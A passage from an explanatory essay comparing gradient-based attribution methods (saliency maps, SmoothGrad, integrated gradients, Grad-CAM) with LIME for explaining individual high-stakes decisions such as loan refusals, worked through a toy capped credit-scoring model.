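# Explaining machine-learning decisions that affect people's lives: gradient methods compared with LIME and SHAP

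## What it means to explain one decision

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field that studies how to explain why a machine-learning model gave the output it did. Some of this research covers models as a whole, and some covers single outputs, such as the score that led a bank to refuse one applicant, the alert on one patient's scan, or the risk rating in one prisoner's parole file. Among the methods for single outputs, gradient methods need access to the model's internals because they compute how the output changes as each input changes. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and most forms of SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) need only the model's outputs, so anyone who can choose the inputs and see the resulting outputs can use them.

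How much an explanation matters depends on the consequences of the output. In *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, the Alan Turing Institute's guidance for the British public sector, Leslie (2019) contrasts a spam filter with a system that looks for cancer in blood samples, and mail sorting with police use of facial recognition. "High-stakes" decisions are those with serious consequences for a person. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start from the examples of loans, job interviews and places on graduate programmes.

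### Models, scores and thresholds

A machine-learning model is a program that a computer has worked out from examples, rather than one that a person wrote line by line. Suppose a lender keeps a table of past loans. Each row describes one borrower, and each column holds one *feature*, such as income, debt or the number of missed payments. A further column, the target, records whether the borrower repaid. A training algorithm searches for a rule that predicts the target from the features with few mistakes, and that rule is the *model*. In *Terminology*, Molnar points out the easily missed assumption that the features mean something to people. If nobody can interpret the numbers in a column, an explanation based on that column will not help anyone.

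The model takes a new applicant's features and returns a number, the *score*. To turn the score into a decision, the bank chooses a *threshold* and lends only to applicants on one side of it. A refused applicant who asks "why?" is therefore asking both why the model gave this score and why the bank set the threshold where it did. The methods compared here can help explain the score, but the threshold is a business decision that no computation on the model can justify.

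Günther and colleagues describe a *local post-hoc explanation* as an account of what a model did with one case, produced by a procedure that takes the model and the case as input. "Local" means that the account covers a single case, and "post-hoc" means that it is produced after training. One form, an *attribution*, gives each feature a number for its share in the output. Another, a *counterfactual explanation*, states what would have had to differ to change the decision. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of an applicant who would have qualified with $5,000 less debt and 50% more savings. Both forms describe the model rather than the world, so an attribution that puts most of the weight on missed payments shows that the model's score depends on them, but not that they cause people to default.

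### Two senses of "black box"

Writers in this field use "black box" for two different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

A *black-box model* is a model whose route from input to output people cannot follow, even if they have its code. The code for a neural network doesn't explain what the network does with a loan application, because that depends on the weights, which are numbers set during training. The programmer writes only a short, generic program that defines layers of simple arithmetic and a procedure for adjusting the weights. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, notes that a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, which no person could trace.

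*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) points out that the parameters, besides being numerous, can interact nonlinearly, so someone who knows every value still finds it almost impossible to understand or predict how a particular input becomes a particular output. One weight's effect depends on many others, so reading the weights one by one does not explain the output. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) extends the point to training, where designers with full access to the learning process may still not understand how the network learned what it did.

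Some writers object to calling a complex model a black box. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a paper on certifying machine-learning systems, argues that a model's owner can rerun any calculation and inspect every intermediate value, whereas a real black box would show only inputs and outputs. This disagreement is partly about words, but it also points to why gradient methods are possible. A computer can work out exactly how a function responds to each input even when no person understands the function.

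The other use of "black box" describes how a method approaches a model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argued for treating every model as a black-box function, because a method that never looks inside the model will work on any model, including one that later replaces it. *Methods Overview* breaks such methods into four steps: take some data, alter it, get the model's predictions for the altered data, and combine the results. These steps don't require the model to be obscure, and Molnar remarks that such methods treat models as black boxes "even if they are not".

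It is clearer to name explanation methods by the access they need and to keep "black box" for models that people cannot follow. A *query-only method* needs only the model's outputs for chosen inputs. A *gradient method* needs the model's internals, so many authors call it a white-box method. Usage in the literature varies. Günther and colleagues, for instance, list LIME among gradient-based explanations because they regard it as an approximation to a gradient, although it is a query-only method by the definition above.

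Secrecy also makes decisions harder to explain. Rudin, who favors building models that people can read directly, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated to understand or if it is proprietary, and notes that a model can be one without being the other. When the makers of a complicated model publish it, outsiders at least know which features it uses and what form the calculation takes. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool, in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin has evidence that COMPAS is not complicated, but the company keeps it secret, and outside researchers may not even be able to run test cases on such a model.

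### Four people who want an explanation

In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) sort the people who want explanations by their knowledge and goals. The resulting groups are developers, operators (professionals who decide with the model's help), validators (auditors) and subjects (the people the decision affects). One person may fill more than one role.

Developers look for faults in the model. They know the technology well but often know little about lending or medicine. They can usually see the weights, gradients and training data, and can query the model as often as they like. They were also the main users of explanations when *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) reported on interviews inside organisations. Engineers and data scientists there mostly used local explanations to check a model before release, and seldom to explain anything to the people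 affected. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) cites earlier research in which data scientists, despite their technical skill, often over-trusted explanation tools and misused them.

The loan officer, the doctor and the judge, by contrast, know their domain but have little technical training, and they must decide whether to follow the model in a particular case. According to *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, such experts typically ask whether a prediction agrees with what their field already knows. Learning what the score leaves out can be just as important. Rudin writes that COMPAS scores do not account for the seriousness of the current crime. Judges must factor it in themselves, but many may not know that they need to.

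Professionals normally see the score and whatever display the supplier has built around it. Their employers may not see much more. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important. Only 24% of firms claim a deep understanding of those systems, and 81% rely mainly on the supplier's assurances. The figures are self-reported by about 100 firms and cover all kinds of AI, not just credit models. Still, firms have no obvious reason to understate their understanding. A Bank official told the UK Parliament that in an earlier survey only 34% of management felt they fully understood the models they were using.

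*GFGE* names two questions for the person affected by a decision: why did it happen, and what could change it? In practice, people ask about more than how a system calculates its result. *Information That Matters* (2024) describes interviews in which participants questioned a researcher about two AI systems to decide whether to adopt them. Those who thought a system risky wanted to know why anyone was deploying it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. They were not contesting a decision about themselves, so the finding may not apply to refused loan applicants, but no attribution would have answered the question about motives. Affected people also have the least access to the system. A refused applicant typically sees only the result of their own application and cannot find out what a slightly different one would have scored. Even where the law gives applicants a right to an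 explanation, they depend on the organisation that made the decision to produce it.

Auditors, including compliance officers and regulators, care about patterns: whether the model treats groups of people differently, breaks down on unusual cases, and meets the rules. They want more technical detail than a customer does. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, pass on advice from the international body of insurance supervisors that firms should tailor the depth of an explanation to its reader. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that the formality an auditor requires can conflict with the simplicity an end user wants. A single document is therefore unlikely to satisfy both.

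What auditors can see varies a great deal. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, which lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs, from white-box access to the weights and gradients, with various partial arrangements in between. They add "outside-the-box" access, meaning training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. To public knowledge, they wrote in January 2024, voluntary outside audits of leading AI systems had relied mainly on queries. (A bank's supervisor, who has legal powers, may be able to demand more.)

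*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least query access, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and shows how that system would behave in use. I don't think Casper and colleagues contradict this when they argue, in effect, that query access is only a minimum. Their reasons are that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so auditors see only what they think to look for, and that a developer who knows the test cases can correct the model's answers on those without fixing the underlying fault.

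### One refused loan

A toy model makes it possible to compare the methods by hand. It has two features. Let *a* stand for the applicant's debt and *b* for missed payments, both scaled so that a point of either counts equally. The risk score is

F(a, b) = min(1, a + b).

The score is the sum of a and b, capped at 1. The bank refuses every applicant who scores 0.7 or more. One applicant has a = 2 and b = 0.5. The sum is 2.5, so the score is 1 and the bank refuses the loan.

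This model is useful because people can read its formula and check an explanation against it, which they couldn't do with a real neural network. Both kinds of method will run on it, since a query-only method works just as well on a readable model as on a black box. The cap is less artificial than it looks, because a score that represents a probability also has to level off.

Most attributions also need a *baseline*, a reference input (or a set of them) to compare the case with. We can't say how much the debt added to the score without specifying the alternative. The first baseline is an applicant with no debt and no missed payments (a = 0 and b = 0), whose score is 0. The refused applicant scores 1, and we want to know how much of that difference is due to the debt and how much to the missed payments.

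Without the cap, debt would clearly contribute 2 points and missed payments 0.5. But the cap removes 1.5 of those 2.5 points, and the formula does not determine which feature should lose them.

### Trust and fairness

People often argue for explaining decisions like this one on grounds of trust and accountability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that insurance supervisors, in their guidance, consider explainability and transparency key to building trust and to holding firms accountable for harms such as unlawful discrimination.

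The claim about trust needs to be qualified before anyone can test it, because trust is only worth having if the model deserves it. A loan officer shows *appropriate reliance* by following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. An officer who follows the model more often after seeing a neat chart may just have become easier to persuade. *Information That Matters* gives some reason to worry about this, since its participants grew more confident after hearing explanations but still had difficulties with understanding.

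The claim about fairness is that explanations help people notice and correct discrimination. The law forbids discrimination on *protected attributes* such as sex or ethnicity. A lender can leave these out of a model but still include a *proxy*, a permitted feature that carries information about them. The toy model uses neither sex nor ethnicity, but if missed payments were more common in one ethnic group, its scores would still differ between groups. An attribution that named "missed payments" would not reveal this to the applicant or the loan officer. For the claim to hold, the explanation must be *faithful*, meaning it reflects what the model computes, and somebody must recognise the problem and change the decision or the model.

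## Computing a gradient explanation from inside the model

The main gradient methods for computing attributions appeared between 2013 and 2017. Most came with an example on which an earlier method had clearly failed, so the easiest way to understand the methods is to go through those examples.

### The gradient and the backward pass

The *partial derivative* of a score with respect to one feature is the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. The *gradient* is the list of these rates, one per feature. For example, the toy lender computes its score as min(1, a + b), so an applicant with a debt of 0.3 and missed payments of 0.2 scores 0.5. Adding 0.01 of debt raises the score by 0.01, so the rate for debt is 1. The rate for missed payments is also 1, so the gradient is (1, 1).

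An outsider could estimate these rates by slightly changing one feature at a time and querying the model again. That takes one extra query per feature, or 10,000 for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. *Backpropagation* computes all the rates in one backward pass through the network. Every neural-network library includes it because training uses it to differentiate the prediction error with respect to the weights, which the program then adjusts. To explain a decision, the program keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the score with respect to the inputs.

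The loan model can be written as a small network with one *ReLU*, a unit that outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The network computes s = a + b, z = 1 − s, h = ReLU(z) and F = 1 − h. For the applicant above, the forward pass gives 0.5 for all four values. The backward pass starts at F and multiplies the rates of change of the individual steps, following the chain rule of calculus. F falls by 1 for each unit of h, h rises one for one with z while z is positive, z falls by 1 for each unit of s, and s rises one for one with a. The gradient for a is therefore (−1) × 1 × (−1) × 1 = 1. The first three factors are the same for b, so the program computes them once and reuses them, which is why one backward pass is enough even for thousands of inputs.

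For the refused applicant (a = 2, b = 0.5), s is 2.5, z is −1.5 and h is 0. A ReLU is flat for negative inputs, so its rate is 0. This makes the whole product 0, so the gradient is (0, 0).

This correctly describes the model, because a slightly smaller debt would leave the score at 1, but it is useless as an explanation of the refusal. Debt and missed payments are the only features that raised the score, and both get zero. This problem, called *saturation*, occurs when a feature has pushed the output to a level where small changes in the feature no longer affect it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates it with almost the same model, a network of two inputs whose output stops changing once their sum passes 1.

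### Saliency maps and gradient times input

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient to explain image classifiers. They started from a linear model, in which the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight shows how much it matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to one particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

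S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀.

The saliency map shows the absolute value of w at each pixel, or the largest of the three absolute values if the image has red, green and blue channels. A small change to a bright pixel affects the score more than the same change to a dark one.

Simonyan and colleagues tested the maps by using them to locate objects in a public competition, although their network had learned only from labels such as "dog", not from positions. Their method misplaced or misnamed the object in 46.4% of images, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which had trained on positions. The maps therefore carry information about where the object is, but the test does not show which pixels the network relied on, since a classifier may rely on the background.

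A saliency map measures how sensitive a score is to each input, not how much each input contributes to it. Suppose a lender's score is three times the debt, plus the number of missed payments. The gradient for debt is 3 for everybody, even an applicant with no debt, for whom debt adds nothing to the score. The gradient also depends on units. If the lender records debt in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the gradient becomes a thousand times larger while the model's decisions stay the same.

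Multiplying each rate by the feature's value fixes both faults. *Gradient times input* gives feature i the number

xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ,

which in a linear model is exactly that feature's term in the sum. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. A baseline of zero therefore comes with the method, whether or not the user has thought about it.

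Zero is sometimes a poor baseline for multiplying the gradient by the input. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If the image file stores black as 0, the product is 0 at every pixel of the ball, so the map cannot highlight it. Similarly, an applicant's empty savings account would get a score of 0 even if the model treated it as a strong warning. Smilkov and colleagues also suspect that some of the sharpness of these maps comes from the photograph, since multiplying by the image copies its edges into the explanation.

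For the refused applicant the method gives 2 × 0 and 0.5 × 0. Saturation remains.

### Noise and SmoothGrad

Raw gradient maps usually look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over areas where a person sees nothing of interest. To investigate one possible cause, Smilkov and colleagues moved an image a very short distance in a random direction and tracked the derivative with respect to a single pixel along the way. The derivative fluctuated sharply, even though the first and last images looked the same to a human eye and the network classified every image in between correctly. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its slope can change abruptly where two linear pieces meet.

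Their remedy is to average. *SmoothGrad* adds random noise to the image n times, computes a map M for each noisy copy, and takes the mean:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise).

Noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well. The maps changed little beyond 50 noisy copies of the image, so the method needs about 50 backward passes instead of one.

The evidence for SmoothGrad is visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and found their maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients, but they had no ground truth to compare with. They also concede that the speckles in plain gradient maps may reflect what the network does, in which case smoothing hides odd behaviour. A tidy map can also mislead because it depends little on the network. In randomisation tests, some methods' maps barely changed when the network's weights were randomised.

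Averaging nearby gradients does not help explain the applicant's refusal. If the noise on each feature has a standard deviation of 0.2, fewer than one noisy copy in ten million has features that sum to less than 1, and all the others have a gradient of (0, 0).

Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if learning it narrows down, in a precise sense, which functions the model might be computing. They prove that a gradient at a single point is not informative if we know only that the model is differentiable. In the loan case, for example, a score of 1 with a gradient of (0, 0) fits both the capped model and a model that gives every applicant a score of 1. Gradients do become informative if the developer can guarantee that the model's slopes and curvature are small everywhere, because the slope at one applicant then provides some information about similar applicants.

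### Integrated gradients

To get past saturation, a method has to evaluate the model at inputs other than the saturated one. Removing one feature at a time isn't enough, because if the refused applicant had no missed payments, the debt of 2 would still keep the score at 1, and missed payments would again get an attribution of zero.

Shrikumar and colleagues address this with DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's value with its value on a baseline input. In the loan network, z goes from 1 on the zero baseline to −1.5 on the actual input, and h goes from 1 to 0. The change in h is 0.4 times the change in z, and DeepLIFT uses that ratio where backpropagation would use the local rate of 0. A single backward pass then gives debt 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and missed payments 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

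Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) objected in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, and they gave an example of such a pair. The chain rule holds for true derivatives but not, in general, for the ratios of finite changes that DeepLIFT uses, so the result can depend on how the network is implemented.

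Their own method, *integrated gradients*, keeps true gradients and collects them along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the case x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here α is the fraction of the line already covered. The integral is the average rate for feature i along the line, and the method multiplies it by the distance the feature has moved.

For the refused applicant, the line from (0, 0) to (2, 0.5) passes through the points (2α, 0.5α), where the sum is 2.5α. This stays below 1 until α = 0.4. Over the first 40% of the line the gradient is (1, 1), and over the remaining 60% it is (0, 0). The average rate for each feature is therefore 0.4, which gives

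- debt: 2 × 0.4 = 0.8
- missed payments: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

The two numbers add up to 1, which is the applicant's score minus the baseline's score of 0. The cap removes 1.5 points, and integrated gradients subtracts 1.2 of them from debt and 0.3 from missed payments, reducing both by the same proportion.

The applicant can't tell from these figures what to change. Missed payments have a share of 0.2, but clearing them would leave the score at 1, and so would cutting the debt by 0.8. To get below the refusal threshold of 0.7 with the same missed payments, the applicant would need a debt of less than 0.2.

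#### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues chose the method by listing properties that any attribution should have. They had given up on judging methods by experiment alone, because when an explanation looks wrong it is hard to know whether the fault lies in the method, the model or the altered data used for the test. The list has these entries:

- *Sensitivity*: if the case and the baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. Plain gradients fail this whenever the model saturates.
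- *Implementation invariance*: networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the score minus the baseline's score.
- *Dummy*: a feature that never affects the output gets zero.
- *Linearity*: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the case and in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

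By a 2004 theorem from the economics of cost sharing, any method with all of these properties, except perhaps symmetry, must collect gradients along a path from the baseline to the case or average over several such paths. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the straight line is the only single path that guarantees symmetry. Averages over several paths can also have all the properties, and Shapley values, on which SHAP rests, are one such average. The properties therefore rule out many methods but leave more than one. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP among the methods that have implementation invariance, so that property is not unique to integrated gradients.

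#### How many steps

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over m evenly spaced points on the line, which takes one gradient calculation per point. With m = 12 in the loan case, four points fall on the slope, the average rate is 4/12, and the attributions are about 0.67 and 0.17. Their total is 0.83, but it should be 1. With m = 128, 51 points fall on the slope and the total is 0.996.

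Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of its proper value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the total each time and add steps if it is off. *Deep Model Explainability*, a chapter of an online textbook on credit scoring, runs this check on a small neural network trained on Taiwanese credit card defaults. With 128 steps, the attributions for one customer add up to 2.5740, while the scores differ by 2.5803, a gap of 0.24%. Both figures are in log-odds, not probabilities. The check detects only a bad approximation of the integral. In the loan case, attributing 0.5 to each feature would also pass, because the total would still be 1.

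Most of the applications that Sundararajan and colleagues describe help a developer learn about a model. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, attributions showed that the name "charles" had become a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions, which led to the discovery of a flaw in the network's design. For a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of retinas, the attributions were concentrated on a few spots that seemed to be lesions, with positive values around the edges and negative values inside. Sundararajan and colleagues also acknowledge that integrated gradients leaves out interactions between features. If a lender's model penalised debt only in applicants who had also missed payments, the method would return one number for each feature without showing that the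 penalty for debt depended on missed payments.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM fixes a different problem, which appears when an image contains more than one object. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a cat and a dog for which some gradient-based pixel maps look nearly the same whether they explain the class "cat" or the class "dog". Such a map can't explain why the network chose one class over the other.

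Their method works on *convolutional networks*, a common design for images. Layers in such a network produce *feature maps*, small grids that record how strongly some visual pattern appears in each part of the picture. Later layers respond to more complex patterns, such as parts of an object, but still keep track of position, and so Selvaraju and colleagues stop the backward pass at the last convolutional layer instead of going all the way to the pixels. For each feature map Aᵏ they average the gradient of the class score y over the Z cells of the grid,

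αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ,

and then add up the maps with these weights, keeping only positive totals:

L = ReLU(Σ αₖ Aᵏ).

Suppose a network for chest X-rays has one feature map for dense patches and one for healthy lung texture, with weights of 2 and −1 for the class "pneumonia". In a cell where the two maps have values of 3 and 1, the total is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and the heat map highlights that cell. In a cell where they have values of 0 and 4, the total is −4, which the ReLU turns into 0.

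When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps to locate objects, Grad-CAM's error was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for gradient saliency maps on the same network. But Grad-CAM's maps have lower resolution. On the networks they used, the heat map has 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches smoothly over the picture, so a small lesion may occupy a fraction of one cell. The ReLU is also a problem in medicine, because it leaves both irrelevant regions and evidence against the disease blank, and a doctor can't tell which is which. Only experiments with clinicians can establish whether they decide better with such heat maps.

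### Practical limits

A lender that rents its model from a supplier may have neither the weights nor a service that runs the backward pass and returns the result. In other cases, restrictions on access favor gradient methods. *Trans-XFed* (2025), which assesses companies' credit in supply chains, trains one model across several institutions that don't pool their data. It proposes integrated gradients partly because the data and gradients can stay with each institution.

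Decision trees have no usable gradient, whoever holds them. A tree sorts applicants by tests such as "more than two missed payments?" and gives everyone who passes the same tests the same score. The score is a staircase, with a gradient of zero on each step and none at all at the jumps. Integrating along a path doesn't help, since the zeros add up to zero while the score has changed. (*Gradient boosting*, a popular way to build models out of many trees, gets its name from gradients that it uses in training. The finished model is still a staircase.)

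This is a serious restriction for lending. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) finds that two kinds of tree ensemble beat every neural network it tested on credit risk, in line with a decade of earlier comparisons. TreeSHAP, a form of SHAP made for trees, is used to explain those models instead.

#### Score or probability

Most classifiers end with a step that turns raw scores into probabilities. For a single score, this step is usually a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and for several classes a softmax, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Whoever computes the explanation has to choose whether to explain the raw score or the probability.

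A sigmoid flattens at both ends, so explaining the probability brings saturation back. Shrikumar and colleagues' 2016 paper gives an example with two inputs that are added together before the sigmoid. If one input is 100 and the other is 0, the first gets credit for the entire rise in probability, from 0.5 to 1. If both are 100, each gets 0.25, even though an input of 100 adds 100 to the sum in both cases. With a softmax, the probability of one class can also rise just because the scores of other classes fall. For this reason, Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores when they generated images typical of a class. Grad-CAM uses raw scores too.

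In the loan case, explaining the raw sum a + b removes the difficulty. The plain gradient is (1, 1), and gradient times input gives 2 for debt and 0.5 for missed payments. Because the refusal threshold of 0.7 is below the cap, a bank that used the raw sum would refuse the same people. Explaining either the raw sum or the capped score is defensible, but an explanation is hard to check if it doesn't specify which of the two it adds up to.

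Most people still want to know about probabilities. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) puts the softmax inside the integration path, so that the attributions sum exactly to the change in probability. These attributions are assigned to the network's layers and show where in the network the prediction formed.

#### The baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal, such as a black image. *Trans-XFed* describes the usual baseline as an input with every feature set to zero. *Deep Model Explainability* argues against an all-zero baseline for credit data because a credit limit of zero is negative information about an applicant rather than missing information, and because a refusal notice should name the features that distinguish the applicant from a typical one. It uses the average of the training data as the baseline instead.

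The zero baseline is easier to defend in the toy model, where it describes a possible applicant, and in pipelines that rescale every feature to have an average of zero, where it describes the average applicant. A different baseline can still change every number in the explanation.

### Transformers and credit tables

The transformer, the network behind large language models, has its own version of these problems. Its input is text, and a word can't change by a tiny amount, so programs take the gradient with respect to the list of numbers that represents each word or word fragment. At each position in the text, *attention* combines information from other positions, using weights that a softmax scales to add up to 1.

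Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found that the softmax in attention causes a problem similar to saturation. Suppose two positions carry the same information and each has an attention weight of 0.5. If one is suppressed, the softmax moves its weight to the other and the output stays the same. Each position's attention score therefore has a gradient close to zero, although suppressing both would change the output. They correct this by flattening the softmax during the backward pass, so that less relevant positions enter the calculation and the gradient no longer cancels out. On seven language models and several text-classification tasks, the modified gradients identified influential inputs better than earlier gradient methods did.

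*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) uses an approach that resembles Grad-CAM. It weights the channels of an attention layer by their gradients and combines them with a measure of how much attention each word fragment receives. *FinTRec* (2025) applies a similar combination to a transformer that personalises offers for a financial firm's customers, to trace which past visits led to a recommendation. It cites fair-lending law as one motive and leaves applying integrated gradients to its data for future study.

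Gradients are no longer the best tool for finding which internal parts of a language model produce a behaviour. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka Attribution* that gradient methods need only one backward pass but can miss parts that matter. Their alternative learns a mask that switches parts of the network off, and it leads a public benchmark with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. But the mask has to be trained on many examples of a task, so it describes the model's behaviour on that task and doesn't explain one person's result.

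The older methods are better suited to neural networks that work on tables of patients or borrowers. *Explainable AI for Infection Prevention and Control* (2025) uses integrated gradients on several such networks to find what predicts outcomes for patients in an Irish hospital, and notes that clinical researchers still rarely use the method on tabular data.

Gradient methods are appealing partly because they are fast. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) explained the same small networks with several methods. On a test set of 1,000 cases, gradient times input took about 0.01 seconds, integrated gradients 2 seconds, LIME 15 seconds, and a version of SHAP for neural networks 33 seconds. The data were synthetic, so Katakam knew which features were irrelevant. On the simplest task, integrated gradients still gave those features about 25% of the total attribution, compared with 16% for SHAP and 17% for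 LIME. However, Katakam judged the explanations against the rule that generated the data. If the network had picked up accidental patterns in the irrelevant features, an explanation that showed them would be right about the network. On real credit card defaults, the methods hardly differed in a test of how well each ranks features overall.

Gradient methods may become more relevant to lending if neural networks replace tree-based models there, which has begun to look possible. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. TabPFN-3 ranked first. It is a neural network trained beforehand on a large collection of other tables, and it takes the lender's past loans as part of its input. Its lead over gradient boosting was narrow, and boosted trees with a separate explanation method remain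 the standard. Such a network is differentiable in principle, but its score for an applicant depends on the other borrowers in the table as well as the applicant's own features. Baesens and colleagues consider it an open question whether attributions for such a model stay stable when those borrowers change, and whether they reflect the lender's own customers or patterns from the earlier training.

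## Computing a LIME explanation from the model's answers alone

A lender that can't use gradient methods because its model is built from trees or belongs to a supplier can still send the model an application and read the score. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which builds an explanation from such queries. Even when a model is too complicated to describe as a whole, a simple formula can sometimes approximate it well around a single case. LIME fits such a formula, called the *surrogate*, and uses its coefficients as the explanation.

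### The algorithm

To explain a case x, the program goes through these steps:

1. Divide the case into parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a letter. In the new description x′, every part has the value 1, for "present".
2. Make N altered copies by switching random parts off. Each copy has a description z′ in ones and zeros and a matching input z that the model accepts.
3. Send every z to the model f and record the output f(z).
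4. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear formula g that predicts the recorded outputs from the ones and zeros, using only a few of the parts.
6. Report the coefficients of g.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ].

Here ξ(x) is the explanation, and G is the family of simple models from which the program may choose, usually linear ones. L measures how badly g imitates f near the case:

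L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

Each copy z adds its squared error times its weight, πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), to the loss. D is the distance between the copy and the original x, and σ, the *kernel width*, determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. With σ = 1, a copy at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37 and a copy at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02.

The last term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. In the paper, it is zero if the formula has at most K nonzero coefficients and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so the program first selects K parts with the lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares. For the final fit, the published software instead uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large coefficients.

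The time LIME needs depends mostly on how long the model takes to make predictions. With 5,000 copies, explaining a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees took under 3 seconds on a laptop, while explaining one from a large image network took about 10 minutes.

### Words, superpixels and table columns

For text, the parts are words, and LIME switches one off by deleting it or replacing it with a placeholder. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME gave large coefficients to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On religious and atheist websites, the same classifier was right only 57.3% of the time.

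A single pixel means little to a person, so for images the program first groups neighbouring, similar pixels into patches called *superpixels*. To switch one off, the program replaces it with grey, its average colour or a blurred version. The replacement acts as a baseline, so a black one causes the same problem with black objects as in gradient times input. Sound has to be divided into other parts, such as the eight frequency bands that Hjuler, Clemmensen and Das (2025) used in *Exploring Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Speech Emotion Recognition with Distribution-Shift* to explain why a model classified a voice as angry or sad.

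The choice of parts limits what a LIME explanation can express. If a model labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, no list of superpixels can show that, because the tint covers all of them.

LIME handles tables differently. By default, according to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), it splits each numerical column into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the training data. To create an artificial applicant, it picks a range at random in each column and draws a value from it. A column is "on" if the artificial applicant's value falls in the same range as the real applicant's. For a categorical column such as occupation, according to the LIME package's documentation, the program draws values in proportion to their frequency in the training data and records a 1 if the value matches the real applicant's. Someone who can only query the model therefore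 has to find a suitable dataset or supply the ranges by hand.

Each resulting coefficient applies to a statement such as "debt is above 1.5", which is easy to read. But two applicants who fall in the same range on every feature get the same explanation, apart from random variation, even if the model gives them different scores. Explanations may also differ considerably between two nearly identical applicants if they fall on either side of a range boundary.

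The number of ranges also affects the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear model at a point in the middle of evenly spread data. With four ranges the coefficients were clearly different from zero, but with five they nearly all vanished. For a linear model, the coefficient depends on the difference between the average value in the case's own range and the average across the other ranges, which is zero for the middle range of five. If zero is right because an average debt adds nothing compared with a typical applicant, the coefficient should be zero for any number of ranges.

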